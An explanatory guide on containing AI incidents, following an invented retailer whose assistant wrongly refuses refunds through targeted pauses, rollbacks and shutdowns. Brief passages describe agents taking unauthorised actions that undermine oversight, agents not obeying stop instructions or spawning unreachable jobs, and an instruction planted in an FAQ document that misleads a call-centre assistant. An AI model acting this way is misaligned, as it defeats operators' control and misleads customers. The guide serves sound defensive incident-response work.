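# The First Hours of an AI Incident: Pausing One Use Case or the Whole System, and What to Record Before Explaining

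## What an AI incident is and what the first hours must achieve

An AI incident is an event in which the behaviour of an AI system in use causes or nearly causes harm. The system may be a chatbot, a program that scores loan applications, a software agent that carries out tasks by itself, or a driverless car. The people who run it usually have to make most of the decisions of the first hours before they know what went wrong.

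In an invented case, an online retailer runs an assistant that does four jobs for customers: it tracks orders, answers product questions, books repairs and decides refund requests. Each is a use case, meaning one job the system does for one group of people. The retailer accepts returns within 30 days. At 9:40 on a Tuesday, a customer complains that the assistant refused a refund on a kettle bought 12 days earlier. By 10:15, the support desk has found three more refusals like it. The other three jobs look normal, though nobody has checked them closely.

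The assistant has several parts. The central one is a large language model that the retailer rents from another company. That company is called the provider, and the retailer is called the deployer because it uses the system in its own work. The model receives written instructions before every conversation, with a separate set for each job. Software searches an index of policies and manuals and gives the model passages that seem relevant. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. Tools let the model look up a purchase date or order a payment. Filters check what customers type and what the assistant replies. The users are also part of the system, since their wording affects the answer.

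The fault could lie in almost any of these. The provider may have changed the model overnight, or a colleague may have edited the refund instructions on Monday. An old policy with a 10-day limit may still be in the index and occasionally come up in searches. The model, the index and the filters are shared components, meaning that several use cases depend on them, so refunds may only be where the fault first appeared.

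The response needs an incident lead, the one person with authority to order a pause and approve what the company says. The lead can order a targeted pause, which stops refunds while the other jobs run, or a full shutdown, which stops everything. Both are forms of containment, which is action to stop harm from continuing or spreading before anyone knows its cause. During a pause, a fallback does the work. Here the fallback is support staff using the written policy, but elsewhere it may be a set of fixed rules or an older version of the system. A rollback, which returns the model, its instructions or its settings to an earlier version, can also contain the failure if it undoes the change that caused it.

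### Definitions of an AI incident

Whether the retailer's morning counts as an incident depends on which definition the staff use. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is the standard American guide to computer incidents, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. It uses the definition in a 2014 federal law, under which an incident is an occurrence that, without lawful authority, endangers the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or an information system, or one that breaks or threatens to break the law or security policies. At the retailer nobody has broken in, no data has leaked and the service is up. The refusals might meet the definition if they breach consumer law, but the guide covers only cybersecurity events, so a security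 team working from it could reasonably close the ticket.

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) defines an AI incident as behaviour that departs unexpectedly from ethical norms or safety standards, by more than society or the organisation will tolerate. This does not require an intruder, and the refusals probably qualify. The weak point is the word "tolerate", since a company that tolerates a lot will have few incidents by this measure. The institute also observes that staff often treat an AI incident as a cybersecurity matter at first, and only later analysis points to the AI.

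Harm is a simpler test. *Role of ISO/IEC 25870* (Garris) quotes a draft international standard on incident reports, due in October 2027, which defines an incident as an "event associated with an AI system that results or can result in harm", near misses included. In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, uses much the same test. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) reports that 95% of 169 incidents between 1988 and 2021 involved no attacker, so a definition built around attackers is too narrow. The sample comes from media reports, so it would miss attacks that victims kept quiet, and it ends before the spread of chatbots, so today's share may well be different.

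In October 2026, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, defined a narrower term, the "SI control incident". SI stands for "super intelligence", but the term covers present-day AI agents. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that US agencies have begun to write "super intelligence" instead of AI because an executive order in September told them to. In an SI control incident, an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that undermine the limits its operator has set on its task or on human oversight. The AI system is the source of the trouble, whereas in a cybersecurity incident a system or its information is the target. The refund assistant probably falls outside this definition because it made its bad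 decisions within its own job. It would fall inside if it had started sending payments that it had no permission to make.

### The response cycle and the place of the first hours

Computer security teams have long followed a cycle of preparation, detection, containment, recovery and learning. In NIST's 2012 guide, the review after one incident fed into preparation for the next. Nelson and colleagues replaced this cycle in 2025. They explain that incidents used to be fairly rare and teams usually finished with one in a day or two, but recovery now often takes weeks or months, and teams can't wait until it ends to apply what they learn. In their version, preparation is ongoing work that supports detection, response and recovery, and teams can feed lessons back at any time.

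The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, separates containment from repair in a five-phase plan. Containment includes disabling a tool, restricting a risky feature or going back to an earlier model. Finding the root cause, cleaning the data and retraining the model come afterwards. This distinction is useful for AI because the later work can be very slow. Brennen says that understanding a failure can take weeks, and wants every system to have a short-term containment plan before it goes into use.

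The first hours run from when somebody notices the failure until the harm has stopped and the first messages and reports have gone out. They cover the end of detection and all of containment. Microsoft aims to reduce active harm within the first hour. Its teams spend the next 24 hours looking for related cases and widening the block, and then repair the source, however long that takes. Investigation runs alongside containment from the start without delaying it.

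Security teams sometimes let an intruder carry on inside a closed-off environment to gather evidence. Nelson and colleagues warn that this delay can be dangerous and want the team to discuss it with its lawyers beforehand. This reason to wait mostly disappears when the incident is a malfunction. No intruder caused the kettle refusal, and if the retailer lets the assistant run, it learns a little more about the failure but refuses more customers.

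### How AI failures strain the cycle

Opinions differ on how much of the old practice still applies. Robert Saul, who manages the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers with incidents, argues in an abstract for a NIST workshop (2026) that every phase needs rethinking when the target is a model or an agent. Microsoft finds that most of the fundamentals still hold, but that teams lack the information and tools to apply them. In both accounts, the steps stay in the same order but become harder to carry out.

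An AI system's failure may not recur when the same input is tried again. An engineer who feeds a failing input back into ordinary software expects the same failure, and takes its absence after a repair as proof that the repair worked. A language model typically picks each word by chance from weighted options, so the same request can get a refund at 10:20 and a refusal at 10:25. Suppose the assistant refuses a given valid request one time in twenty, independently each time. An engineer who replays it ten times will see ten correct answers about 60% of the time ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$), and needs 59 replays for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. A few clean tests are therefore very weak evidence that the problem is over. Microsoft's approach is a watch period after each fix, with sustained testing under varied conditions.

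Meanwhile, the system keeps running. At 200 valid requests an hour, the same error rate produces ten wrongful refusals an hour, so four hours spent looking for the cause would add forty customers. Microsoft gives a more severe example, in which a gap in a safety filter lets through thousands of harmful outputs before a human reviewer has seen the first.

The cause may also be spread across several parts of the system. A slightly too literal model, an old document in the index and an ambiguous sentence in the instructions can together produce a wrong refusal that none would produce alone. Microsoft warns that an investigation may narrow down the contributing factors without isolating one defect. Different companies may also own different parts. In one of the Japan AI Safety Institute's imagined scenarios, an agent ships goods on an unauthorised order. The developer answers that the model is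 normal, the provider says only that the command was unexpected, and the investigation stalls.

The institute goes too far when it describes AI as updating and evolving by itself during operation. The weights of most deployed language models stay fixed between releases. The changes are in the index, the stored memory, the tools and the version that the provider serves. These changes cause much the same practical difficulty, but they leave traces that the deployer can look for.

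*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined Microsoft's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. Engineers and customers reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services; automatic monitors caught the rest. The generative AI incidents also took about 70% longer to bring under control. Part of the difference in reporting arose because nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview. Another part seems likely to last longer, because many of the monitors were adapted from ones built for other cloud services, and a monitor that checks for failed calls and slow responses does not detect a well-formed but wrong answer.

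Wrong answers made up only 14.5% of the AI incidents that Chen and colleagues classified. The rest were slow or degraded service and failed deployments, so the study describes outages better than the retailer's kind of failure. It also covers only one company, and monitoring may have improved in the almost three years since. It does support acting in the first hours without a diagnosis. Code bugs caused 21.5% of the serious incidents, but code changes made up only 7.6% of the fixes, because engineers under time pressure used quicker measures such as rollback.

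Ordinary software also has intermittent bugs and bugs whose causes are hard to separate. In AI systems both are normal, and the output reads well even when it is wrong.

### Official guidance at the end of 2026

Official guidance is still thin for a plain malfunction. The US government's AI Action Plan gave NIST the job of bringing AI into incident response practice, and NIST held a workshop on the subject on 14 May 2026. There Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, separated attacks on AI, such as stealing a model or poisoning its data, from harm caused by the use or malfunction of AI. They planned one workstream to update the cybersecurity guidance for attacks on AI and another to develop new recommendations for misuse and malfunction. The retailer needs the second, but its stated focus is harm to national security and public safety rather than problems with refunds.

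NIST has since issued two relevant documents. The October paper, issued with NSA and CISA, contains ten voluntary practices, including collecting evidence, shutting down undesired activity and notifying government. Its main audience is organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though the agencies say some practices may also suit deployers. The second document, released on 2 November, reports on the workshop, which drew more than 400 participants. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), NIST's bulletin announcing that report, describes two tasks as future work: updating the cybersecurity guide and working out how developers, deployers and users should divide the responsibilities.

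The other two main texts also have gaps. The Coalition for Secure AI lists biased decisions and harmful outputs among its incident types, but all six of its sample playbooks deal with attacks. Its most useful contribution for the first hours is a table of responsibilities, which makes the incident commander responsible for taking a model offline and the legal and compliance team responsible for the company's external statements. The retailer has given both powers to one person, which is faster but relies more on that person's judgement. Japan's approach book covers malfunctions directly and rates systems by how well staff can observe and control them, but it is a conceptual framework that leaves detailed procedures to later guides.

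Companies are not much better prepared than the officials. In *Thought for the week*, an opinion piece, the lawyer Hengesbaugh (2026) estimates that few organisations have updated their response plans for AI, but offers no survey to support this. Hengesbaugh recommends adding AI to the existing plan, with the same leaders and decision routes, because a separate procedure would cause confusion when an incident also involves privacy or security. At the retailer, a refund failure would then go to people who have run an incident before.

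### The four tasks

The first task is to stop the harm. At 10:15 the retailer does not know why the assistant refuses valid claims, but it can move refunds from the assistant to staff without knowing.

The second task is to keep the evidence. Hengesbaugh lists prompts, outputs, session context, an agent's memory and its tool-call history as material that can vanish quickly. A hurried restart or rollback can erase some of it, so the people who stop the system have to think about preserving evidence as they do so.

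The third is to keep an incident record, a running log of facts, times, actions and open questions that begins when somebody notices the failure. One entry is the awareness time, the moment the organisation learned of the incident, from which many legal deadlines run. The retailer should write down both 9:40, when the complaint came in, and 10:15, when staff found the pattern, because a regulator may disagree with the company about which one counts. Another entry is the affected population, in three counts. The exposed are all customers who asked for a refund while the fault was present. The wrongly treated are those to whom the assistant refused a refund that the policy allowed. The harmed are those who lost something as a result, for instance because they gave up and threw the kettle away.

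The fourth is to say only what the company knows. A holding statement is a first message that gives the confirmed facts, the actions taken and the time of the next update, but no cause. By late morning the retailer can say that its assistant has wrongly refused some refunds, that staff now decide all refund requests, and that it will give another update at four o'clock. It cannot yet say that an old document caused the wrong refusals, or that the other three jobs are unaffected.

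## The controls that can stop part of a system or all of it

At 10:15 the retailer's incident lead wants the wrong refusals to stop. Depending on what the engineers have built, the lead can block one kind of request, have a person approve each decision, slow the assistant down, cancel its access to the payment system, turn off refunds everywhere or only in one country, roll back to last week's version, or turn off the whole assistant. The lead can use most of these controls without knowing the cause, but rolling back helps only if a recent change caused the problem.

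### Where the list comes from

Most of the list goes back to *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. It sorts the ways of restricting a released model into five groups: restrictions on users, limits on how often they can use the model, restrictions on its capabilities or features, restrictions on use cases, and shutdown. Much of this comes from an appendix to an earlier paper by Shevlane and colleagues. O'Brien, Ee and Williams wrote for the companies that develop the most powerful models and were worried about catastrophes, such as a user designing a pathogen. Their shutdown group therefore goes well beyond anything the retailer could need, up to physically destroying the system.

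Two of their points also apply to ordinary deployers. An operator can combine controls. In one of their hypothetical cases, a company cuts the number of prompts per hour for everybody except approved customers such as emergency services. They also propose arranging a fallback in advance, in the contract, for any customer who would suffer from an interruption.

O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models because a developer can't restrict a model once other people hold copies. This problem affects only developers. A retailer that runs an open model on its own servers can switch it off more reliably than one that rents a model, because it doesn't depend on a supplier.

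The list has changed little since. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) repeats the five groups, and so does an article in Tech Policy Press (2024), which treats shutdown as a last resort. The Coalition for Secure AI now arranges its containment measures by how the system is built. For a plain chatbot, it suggests stricter filters and a lower temperature, which makes the choice of words less random. For a system that searches documents, it suggests quarantining the data source, and for an agent, disabling tools. Engineers will find this arrangement easier to use because it shows which part to change. But some of the measures are meant for attacks. Blocking a user's internet address, for example, does little about a malfunction.

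| Control | What keeps running at the retailer | Fallback | How to confirm that it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block an input or topic | All four jobs, except for matching requests | A fixed reply with a staff contact | Send known bad requests in many wordings; none should reach the model |
| Require human approval | All four jobs, with slower refund decisions | Staff who know the policy | Every refund decision in the log carries a staff name |
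| Limit the rate | All four jobs, for fewer customers at a time | A queue, or staff for the overflow | Requests per minute stay under the cap |
| Withdraw a tool or credential | Conversation and the other tools | Staff do the action by hand | The payment service's own log shows rejected calls |
| Switch off one use case | Orders, product questions and repairs | Staff decide refunds | Refund requests reaching the model fall to zero |
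| Close one region or user group | Everything for everybody else | Staff for that region or group | Test accounts inside and outside the boundary get different treatment |
| Roll back a version | Everything, on the older version | The older version | Every server reports the old version, and a watch period finds no new errors |
| Shut everything down | Nothing | Staff, a phone line, fixed web pages | The provider's usage record shows no calls from any company account |

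### Blocking, approving and slowing down

A block is software that sits between the customer and the model. It compares each message with a list of phrases, or passes it to a classifier, a smaller model that sorts messages by topic, and sends a fixed reply when it finds a match. Engineers can usually change the list within minutes, but a list that looks for the word "refund" will miss a customer who writes "the kettle leaks and I want my money back." Microsoft calls block lists a losing proposition as a permanent solution because attackers adapt to them. The retailer has a similar problem even without attackers, because its customers word the same request in different ways.

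A filter added in haste can also cause a second incident. In 3.8% of the severe generative AI incidents that Chen and colleagues classified, the main symptom was a faulty content filter, which either let harmful text through or blocked valid requests.

With human approval, the assistant drafts a decision and the software holds it until a member of staff releases or changes it. Somebody can turn this step on by changing a setting if it has already been built. Otherwise, engineers have to write and release new software, which is probably too slow for the first hours. At 200 valid requests an hour and three minutes for each check, the retailer needs ten people doing nothing else. Holding only the refusals would reduce the load, since no customer is harmed by a refund that the assistant grants. Reviewers need to see the purchase date and the written policy as well as the assistant's draft.

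A rate limit caps the number of requests or actions in a given time. It usually sits at the gateway, the entry point that all requests pass through, and can take effect within seconds. Chen and colleagues describe engineers limiting a single customer whose requests were overloading a service. The limit suited that case because the load itself was the problem. When the problem is wrong decisions, a limit only slows the harm. If the retailer cuts refund traffic by 90%, ten wrongful refusals an hour become one, and customers left waiting in the queue may also complain.

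### Taking tools away from an agent

Each of an agent's tools connects to a service such as a payment system, a mail server or a database. The agent's software gains access by presenting a credential, a key or token that shows it has permission. An operator can remove the tool from the list that the software offers the model, or cancel the credential at the service. Removing the tool leaves the credential valid, so any other process that holds it can still use the service, whereas cancelling the credential blocks every process that relies on it.

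Telling the agent to stop is less reliable than having the payment service check the credential and reject the call, which works even if the agent never receives or follows the instruction. For a language model, an instruction is more text in the input. The model will usually follow it, but nobody can guarantee that it will, especially if the agent is already malfunctioning. The agent may also be in the middle of a long operation that has to finish before its software passes on a new message. It may have started other agents or background jobs that never receive the message.

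How quickly a cancelled credential stops working depends on the service. If the service looks up the credential on every call, the next call fails. Many services instead issue tokens that stay valid for a fixed period, often an hour, even if someone cancels them. The operator then has to block the agent's account as well, or wait for the token to expire. If the agent shares its credential with the retailer's website, cancelling it will also stop customers from paying, so it is worth giving each agent, and preferably each use case, its own credential in advance. Staff will also need a list of half-finished work, since an agent may have cancelled an order and then lost the access it needed to refund the customer.

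In the kettle case, withdrawing the payment tool would not stop the wrongful refusals, because the assistant only needs to send the customer a message to refuse a refund. It would also make correctly approved refunds fail.

### Switching off a use case, a region or a group

The usual way to switch off a use case is a feature flag, a setting that a running program checks to decide whether to use a piece of code. With the refund flag off, the software sends refund requests to a staff queue and never calls the model. This works well if each job has its own route through the software. If all four jobs share one chat window and the model works out what the customer wants, the software has to recognise refund requests before the model sees them, and some will still reach the model, as happens with a topic block.

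Adding a condition to the flag limits the pause to one country, one version of the app or one group of customers. Chen and colleagues report an incident in which engineers restored an earlier version of the software that runs the model, but only for users in certain regions. The operator can also set the condition to close the service to everyone except those on an approved list, which O'Brien and colleagues suggest when nobody can tell which users are involved. Limiting a pause by location is imprecise, because customers travel and some hide where they are connecting from.

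A flag change can take up to about three minutes to take effect everywhere, although it seems instant to the person who clicks the flag. That total is based on typical settings, not measurements, from *The Kill Switch With a Latency Budget Your Incident Never Met*, a blog post for engineers. The new value takes one to three seconds to reach copies of the database in other regions. A cache in front of the database may serve the old value for another 30 to 60 seconds. Each server typically checks for the current value only once a minute, and a customer's browser may add a similar wait.

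Whether a three-minute delay matters depends on how fast the system does harm, so the post recommends multiplying the delay by the rate of harm. The retailer's assistant wrongly refuses about ten customers an hour, so a three-minute delay leads to half a wrongful refusal on average, and the retailer doesn't need to pay for a faster switch. An agent that sends 50 wrong emails a second would send 9,000 in the same time. Its program needs a built-in switch that it checks before every action and that engineers can update within seconds.

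For harm that fast, a person may be too slow even if they click immediately. The post recommends an automatic switch that trips when the number of actions, the error rate or the cost passes a threshold. O'Brien and colleagues describe a similar device in a hypothetical case, where the service automatically closes to all but a short list of essential users when more than 3% of responses are unsatisfactory. A threshold that is too low will close a healthy service, so they want mild measures to trigger easily and severe ones to trigger only on strong evidence.

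Someone should time how long each control takes to work. The post suggests rehearsing every quarter and writing the measured delay into the staff instructions, for example, "If the agent is still active after 60 seconds, go to the next control."

### Going back to an earlier version

Restoring old instructions or settings can take minutes. Restoring an old model may be as simple as changing a version name in each request, if the supplier still offers the old version. Restoring a software release can take much longer, depending on preparation. At the software company GitLab, a fix took about six hours to pass through the normal release process, according to a 2021 planning record, *FY22 Q1 Delivery OKR*. Engineers could apply a patch directly to the live system, but this skipped the usual checks. GitLab therefore built a way to go back to the previous release and practised it every week on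 a test copy of the system.

Practising rollbacks matters because they often fail on first use. In *Generic mitigations*, an essay produced by O'Reilly and Google, Mace (2020) observes that far too many teams believe they have a safe rollback and learn during an outage that they don't. AI systems are harder to roll back because their behaviour depends on the model, the instructions, the document index and the tools together. Restoring an earlier version of just one may create a combination that has never run before.

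A rollback is also hard to confirm. If the retailer switches off refunds instead, an engineer can check that no refund requests still reach the model. After a rollback, the model still decides refunds, so the only evidence that the rollback worked is that no valid requests are refused. If the fault was causing one valid request in twenty to fail, the 59 clean results that staff need would take about 18 minutes to arrive, and someone would have to check every refusal during that time. A rarer error would take proportionally longer to check for.

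### Shutting everything down

The retailer can stop the whole assistant by closing the gateway, cancelling the key it uses to call the model, or stopping the servers. New requests then fail within seconds or minutes, though work already in progress may finish. Stopping the servers may erase temporary memory that an investigator will want. Many hosting systems automatically restart a stopped program, so engineers have to turn off that feature as well.

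A full shutdown requires the least understanding of the system, since nobody has to know which jobs share the faulty part. It also relies most heavily on the fallback, which must now do four jobs. O'Brien and colleagues warn that when other companies have built products on a model, a shutdown can break those products, and in some industries the interruption could lead to deaths. They also include a moratorium, a rule that nobody may restart the system until an independent review approves it. A smaller company could adopt a modest version, in which only the incident lead can turn the assistant back on.

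### Why a switch can fail

A dashboard that shows "off" proves only that somebody changed a setting. The assistant may still be answering customers.

One reason is cached answers. Many systems store replies to common questions and reuse them to save time and money. A customer who asks how long the return period is could get a stored reply of ten days without a call to the model. The retailer would still be misinforming people even with zero model calls. Engineers have to copy the cache and then empty it, or place the switch in front of it.

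Work that began before the pause can also continue. If customers send refund requests through a form, the requests may wait in a queue until a separate program processes them one at a time. Closing the form doesn't stop that program. Scheduled tasks are even easier to forget. Suppose the retailer has a job that runs on a timer at 2:00 each night, reviews open claims and writes to the customers. The job doesn't use the chat window. If its code doesn't check the refund flag either, the pause will seem to work all afternoon, but the job will still write to customers that night. The simplest precaution is to hold the queue and suspend the timers in the same step that changes the flag, without deleting either.

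There may also be other routes to the model, such as an older interface used by the mobile app, a regional office's own key, or a test server connected to live customer accounts. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to keep a record of everyone who can reach a model, how they reach it and where it runs. A deployer needs a smaller version of this record before an incident, because it is nearly impossible to compile in the first hour.

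Finally, the supplier may hold the control. The Coalition for Secure AI makes the provider responsible for the model and the infrastructure that runs it, and the deployer for its own instructions, filters and incident detection. If the provider changed the model overnight, the retailer can stop calling it but can't change it back. If another company runs the entire assistant, the retailer may only be able to remove the chat window from its website, and the assistant would continue to answer emails. A deployer in this position should insist on at least one switch that it controls itself and an emergency contact at the supplier who has authority to act.

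The retailer can catch all these failures more easily by checking the messages that customers actually receive, the refund decisions in its accounts and the provider's record of calls. It should check them again after the first night.

### Stopping harm without a diagnosis

According to Increment's *What happens when the pager goes off?*, engineers who run large online services commonly reduce the effect on customers "without root-causing" and look for the cause afterwards. Mace calls an action a "generic mitigation" if it works on many kinds of outage and an engineer can use it without fully understanding the current one. As a test of preparation, Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* says staff should be able to carry out at least one containment action within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, without waiting for the cause.

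*How to Fight Production Incidents?* (2022), by Ghosh, Shetty and colleagues, examined 152 severe incidents in Microsoft Teams, the meeting and chat service, all with a complete report written afterwards. These details and the figures below come from Satarin's (2023) slides on the paper. Bugs in code or configuration caused 39.5% of the incidents. Engineers ended 22.4% of them with a rollback and 21.1% with a change to infrastructure, such as adding servers. Only 7.9% ended with a code fix and 13.2% with a configuration fix, so nearly 80% ended without either.

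Engineers may still have dealt with the cause in some of the 80% of cases, for example by adding servers when overloaded servers caused an outage. *Towards Highly Reliable Services with AIOps*, a Microsoft summary by Wang, Bansal and colleagues, applies the 80% to incidents caused by bugs, but Satarin's arithmetic covers all incidents. It is safer to say, from the totals, that at least 47% of the incidents caused by bugs ended without a code or configuration fix, even if every such fix went to one of those incidents. Many of them ended with a rollback, which removes a faulty change without anyone having to know what was wrong with it.

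According to the slides, fixing code or configuration by hand took significantly longer than a rollback. In 30% of the incidents, poor documentation, weak procedures or manual steps delayed mitigation even after engineers had found the cause.

In the later study of generative AI services, Chen and colleagues found a similar spread of remedies. Two researchers independently classified the remedies for severe incidents and agreed closely. Improvised measures ended 22.4% of these incidents, rollback 15.2%, configuration changes 13.0% and infrastructure changes 12.1%. People outside Microsoft's engineering teams, such as partners and customers, ended another 10.0%. The configuration changes include adding or disabling a feature (7.6%), the closest category in the study to a targeted pause.

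The remaining large group, 19.7% of incidents, recovered without intervention. Some of the controls that engineers credit with ending the other incidents therefore probably had no effect.

The study gives only relative durations because company policy kept its authors from publishing the actual figures. *An Empirical Study of Automation Gaps in LLM Serving Systems*, by Ranganathan, Ma and colleagues, gives times in hours for 156 severe incidents from April to June 2025 on a Microsoft platform that runs language models. The median time to mitigation was eight hours in April, seven in May and six in June. The slowest quarter of incidents took more than 32 hours in April, 49 in May and 12 in June.

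Those times are much too long for containment within the first hour. Ranganathan and colleagues attribute the slow cases especially to hotfixes and passing faults. Hotfixes, which are urgent changes to code or configuration, ended 28% of the incidents. In 48%, nobody made a technical change, but a person still had to confirm that none was necessary. Restarts and moving traffic to healthy servers were quicker but together ended only about 13%.

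These data, too, mainly cover outages, and only about five of the 156 incidents involved invalid outputs. Engineers can often see on a graph within minutes that an outage has ended, but wrong refusals may stop, or seem to stop, without any visible signal. The times are therefore weak evidence of how long containment takes when the system is running normally but giving wrong answers.

### Knight Capital

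The best-known case on the other side involved automated share trading without AI. Knight Capital, an American broker, used a program called the router to divide customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. This account comes from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth. That server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter that stopped this function when an order was complete, and had not retested the function. The new code reused the signal that had once switched the old function on. When trading opened on 1 August, seven servers handled orders carrying this signal correctly. On the eighth, the signal started the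 old function, which sent orders repeatedly without registering that it had already filled them.

Knight's technology staff looked for the fault while the router stayed connected to the market. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, presumably because they suspected the new release. Incoming orders then triggered the old function on all eight servers instead of one. This made the problem worse, according to the SEC's order, which does not quantify the effect. In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, roughly 90,000 a minute. Knight eventually lost over $460 million. It later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges (SEC, 2013).

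Knight's losses grew while its staff looked for the cause. Disconnecting the router would have stopped the orders whichever server was at fault, so the staff did not need to find the cause first. The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned, and that its technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system had sent 97 emails mentioning the old function by name. They were a useful clue, but nobody acted on them before the market opened or used them in the diagnosis afterwards.

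The case is a reason not to assume that rollback is always safe. Removing the new code restored the old program, but incoming orders still used the signal with its new meaning. The retailer could have the same problem if it restored last month's refund instructions but kept today's policy index and tools. Mace concedes that even a generic mitigation requires some idea of what kind of failure is under way. Moving traffic away from a server with a bad release achieves little if the next server installs the same release half an hour later.

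Knight's case also shows that a fixed time target can be too long. A firm that could disconnect its router within 60 minutes would meet Microsoft's test, but Knight's 45 minutes of trading would already have been over. Even under pressure, Knight's staff could have tested the rollback by removing the new code from one healthy server and watching it for a minute. They would probably have seen it start to malfunction and left the other six alone.

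## Choosing between a targeted pause and a full shutdown

At 10:15, the incident lead can easily decide to move refunds to staff. Deciding whether to stop order tracking, product questions and repairs as well is harder, because the lead has to choose before anyone knows whether the fault affects those services.

### Six questions, in order

The lead should first ask whether anyone is in physical danger. If so, the operator should stop every use of the system that could injure somebody and consider other consequences afterwards. The stop itself must also be safe. A driverless car that halts in a fast lane creates a new danger, and so does a hospital that switches off its triage tool while patients are waiting and no staff are ready to take over. The assistant's refund decisions injure nobody, but it also answers product questions, and a wrong answer about how to use a gas heater could injure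 a customer.

The next question is whether the harm is continuing. If a faulty program sent 5,000 wrong letters last night, switching it off this morning won't recall them, and the urgent job is to find out when it runs next. The refund assistant is still wrongly refusing about ten more customers every hour, so a pause would prevent more wrong refusals.

The lead then asks whether staff can undo the harm. The harder it is to undo, the less evidence the lead should need before stopping more of the system. The retailer can pay a customer whom the assistant wrongly refused, provided it can find that customer, but it can't take back a home address that the assistant has shown to a stranger.

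The fourth question is whether the fault lies in one use case or in a shared component. Engineers can start by listing what changed recently and which jobs depend on each changed part. Only refunds use the refund instructions. Refunds, product questions and repairs all search the document index, while order tracking mostly reads the order database. All four jobs use the model. A damaged index would justify stopping three jobs and leaving order tracking on. Engineers can easily overlook this option if they only discuss stopping one job or everything.

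Fifth, is there a fallback? The usual choices are staff, fixed rules or an older version of the system. *AI IR Checklist Eradication*, by the law firm bnh.ai, adds a trusted benchmark model. The firm also wants the organisation to test the replacement for accuracy and for the problem that caused the incident. The retailer's replacement could easily fail the second test, because staff who look up the return period in the same outdated document as the assistant will refuse the same customers.

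The last factor is the damage that stopping seemingly healthy jobs can do. Saul (2026), in *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems*, reports that Amazon Web Services customers often improvise containment and sometimes do more damage than the attacker. Killing an agent halfway through a task can corrupt records that other systems read. Cutting off a document index can take down every service that searches it. Saul gives no counts or named cases, but Saul's team handles such incidents around the clock. Containment can do the same damage when the incident is a malfunction rather than an attack.

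### The case for a targeted pause

The Japan AI Safety Institute makes the fullest case for stopping as little as possible. Its approach book rates a system on two scales. Observability is how well staff can follow the system's state, data and basis for decisions while it runs. Controllability is how well they can limit the effects of its behaviour, ideally by stopping only the part at fault. The two scales give four situations, and the retailer could be in any of them.

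| | Staff can control the system | Staff cannot control the system |
|---|---|---|
| **Staff can observe it** | *Ideal.* The log shows an old policy behind each wrong refusal, and staff remove it from the index | *Limited control.* The log shows the old policy, but a supplier runs the index and nobody there answers |
| **Staff cannot observe it** | *Limited observation.* Each job has its own switch, but no log shows which documents the model read | *Unmanaged.* The retailer has neither useful logs nor a switch of its own |

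The summary edition of the Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) uses the term limited observation for situations in which staff can halt the system but can't get the information they need to trace the cause. It says this leads to inefficient control, such as "overly broad shutdowns". In one of the institute's examples, an AI assistant's document collection contains personal data by mistake. The assistant can keep running if staff can identify and isolate the file; otherwise, they may have to shut down the whole system to stop the leak.

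The institute also imagines an attacker hiding an instruction in an FAQ document that makes a call-centre assistant start telling customers returns are free. Return requests overwhelm the warehouse, nobody can trace the cause, and the company suspends its use of AI. In a better version, monitoring detects the edited document immediately, the system switches to a backup copy, and customers continue to get correct answers.

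That better version leaves out the hardest part of the first hours, which is choosing without a diagnosis, because monitoring has already found the faulty document. The institute also offers no data on how often companies shut down more than they need to. Its claim is plausible, but a broad shutdown isn't necessarily a mistake. If the retailer can't tell which jobs the fault affects, stopping all four may be the best decision available at 10:15, even if an engineer finds at noon that stopping one would have been enough.

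Choosing what to isolate is also difficult. Security teams traditionally isolate a device, server, network or account, but an AI system's behaviour depends on the model, its data and outside services together. The institute acknowledges that staff may over- or underestimate how far a fault reaches. For agents, Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity argues in an abstract in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026) that containment has to work on what an agent has permission to do, rather than on the section of the network where it runs. For example, staff could withdraw an agent's permission to send payments but leave its permission to read orders.

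In the slide deck *AI-IRS*, Nimura (2026), the institute's chief researcher, warns that improving only one of the two scales can cause trouble. A retailer that builds four separate switches but keeps no logs has no good way to tell which one to use.

### The case for a full shutdown

A targeted pause fails if the fault affects more use cases than staff first thought. The fault then keeps harming customers in the use cases still running, and staff may relax because the visible problem has gone away.

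At 10:15 that guess depends on complaints, but a lack of complaints about the other three jobs is weak evidence that they are fine. Customers notice a missing refund and have a reason to protest, but they may not discover for months that their instructions for descaling a kettle were wrong. Suppose the fault does reach the other jobs and harms 20 customers an hour there, or about 12 between 9:40 and 10:15. If each of them had a one in twenty chance of complaining that morning, the support desk would still have a 54% chance of hearing nothing ($0.95^{12} \approx 0.54$).

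The same symptom can also come from different parts of the system. Chen and colleagues list faulty hardware, wrong settings, code defects and misuse as possible causes of unexpected output. In one of their examples, faulty graphics processors make a model produce gibberish. If all four of the retailer's jobs ran on such a processor, a fault that appeared first in refunds could soon appear in any of the other three.

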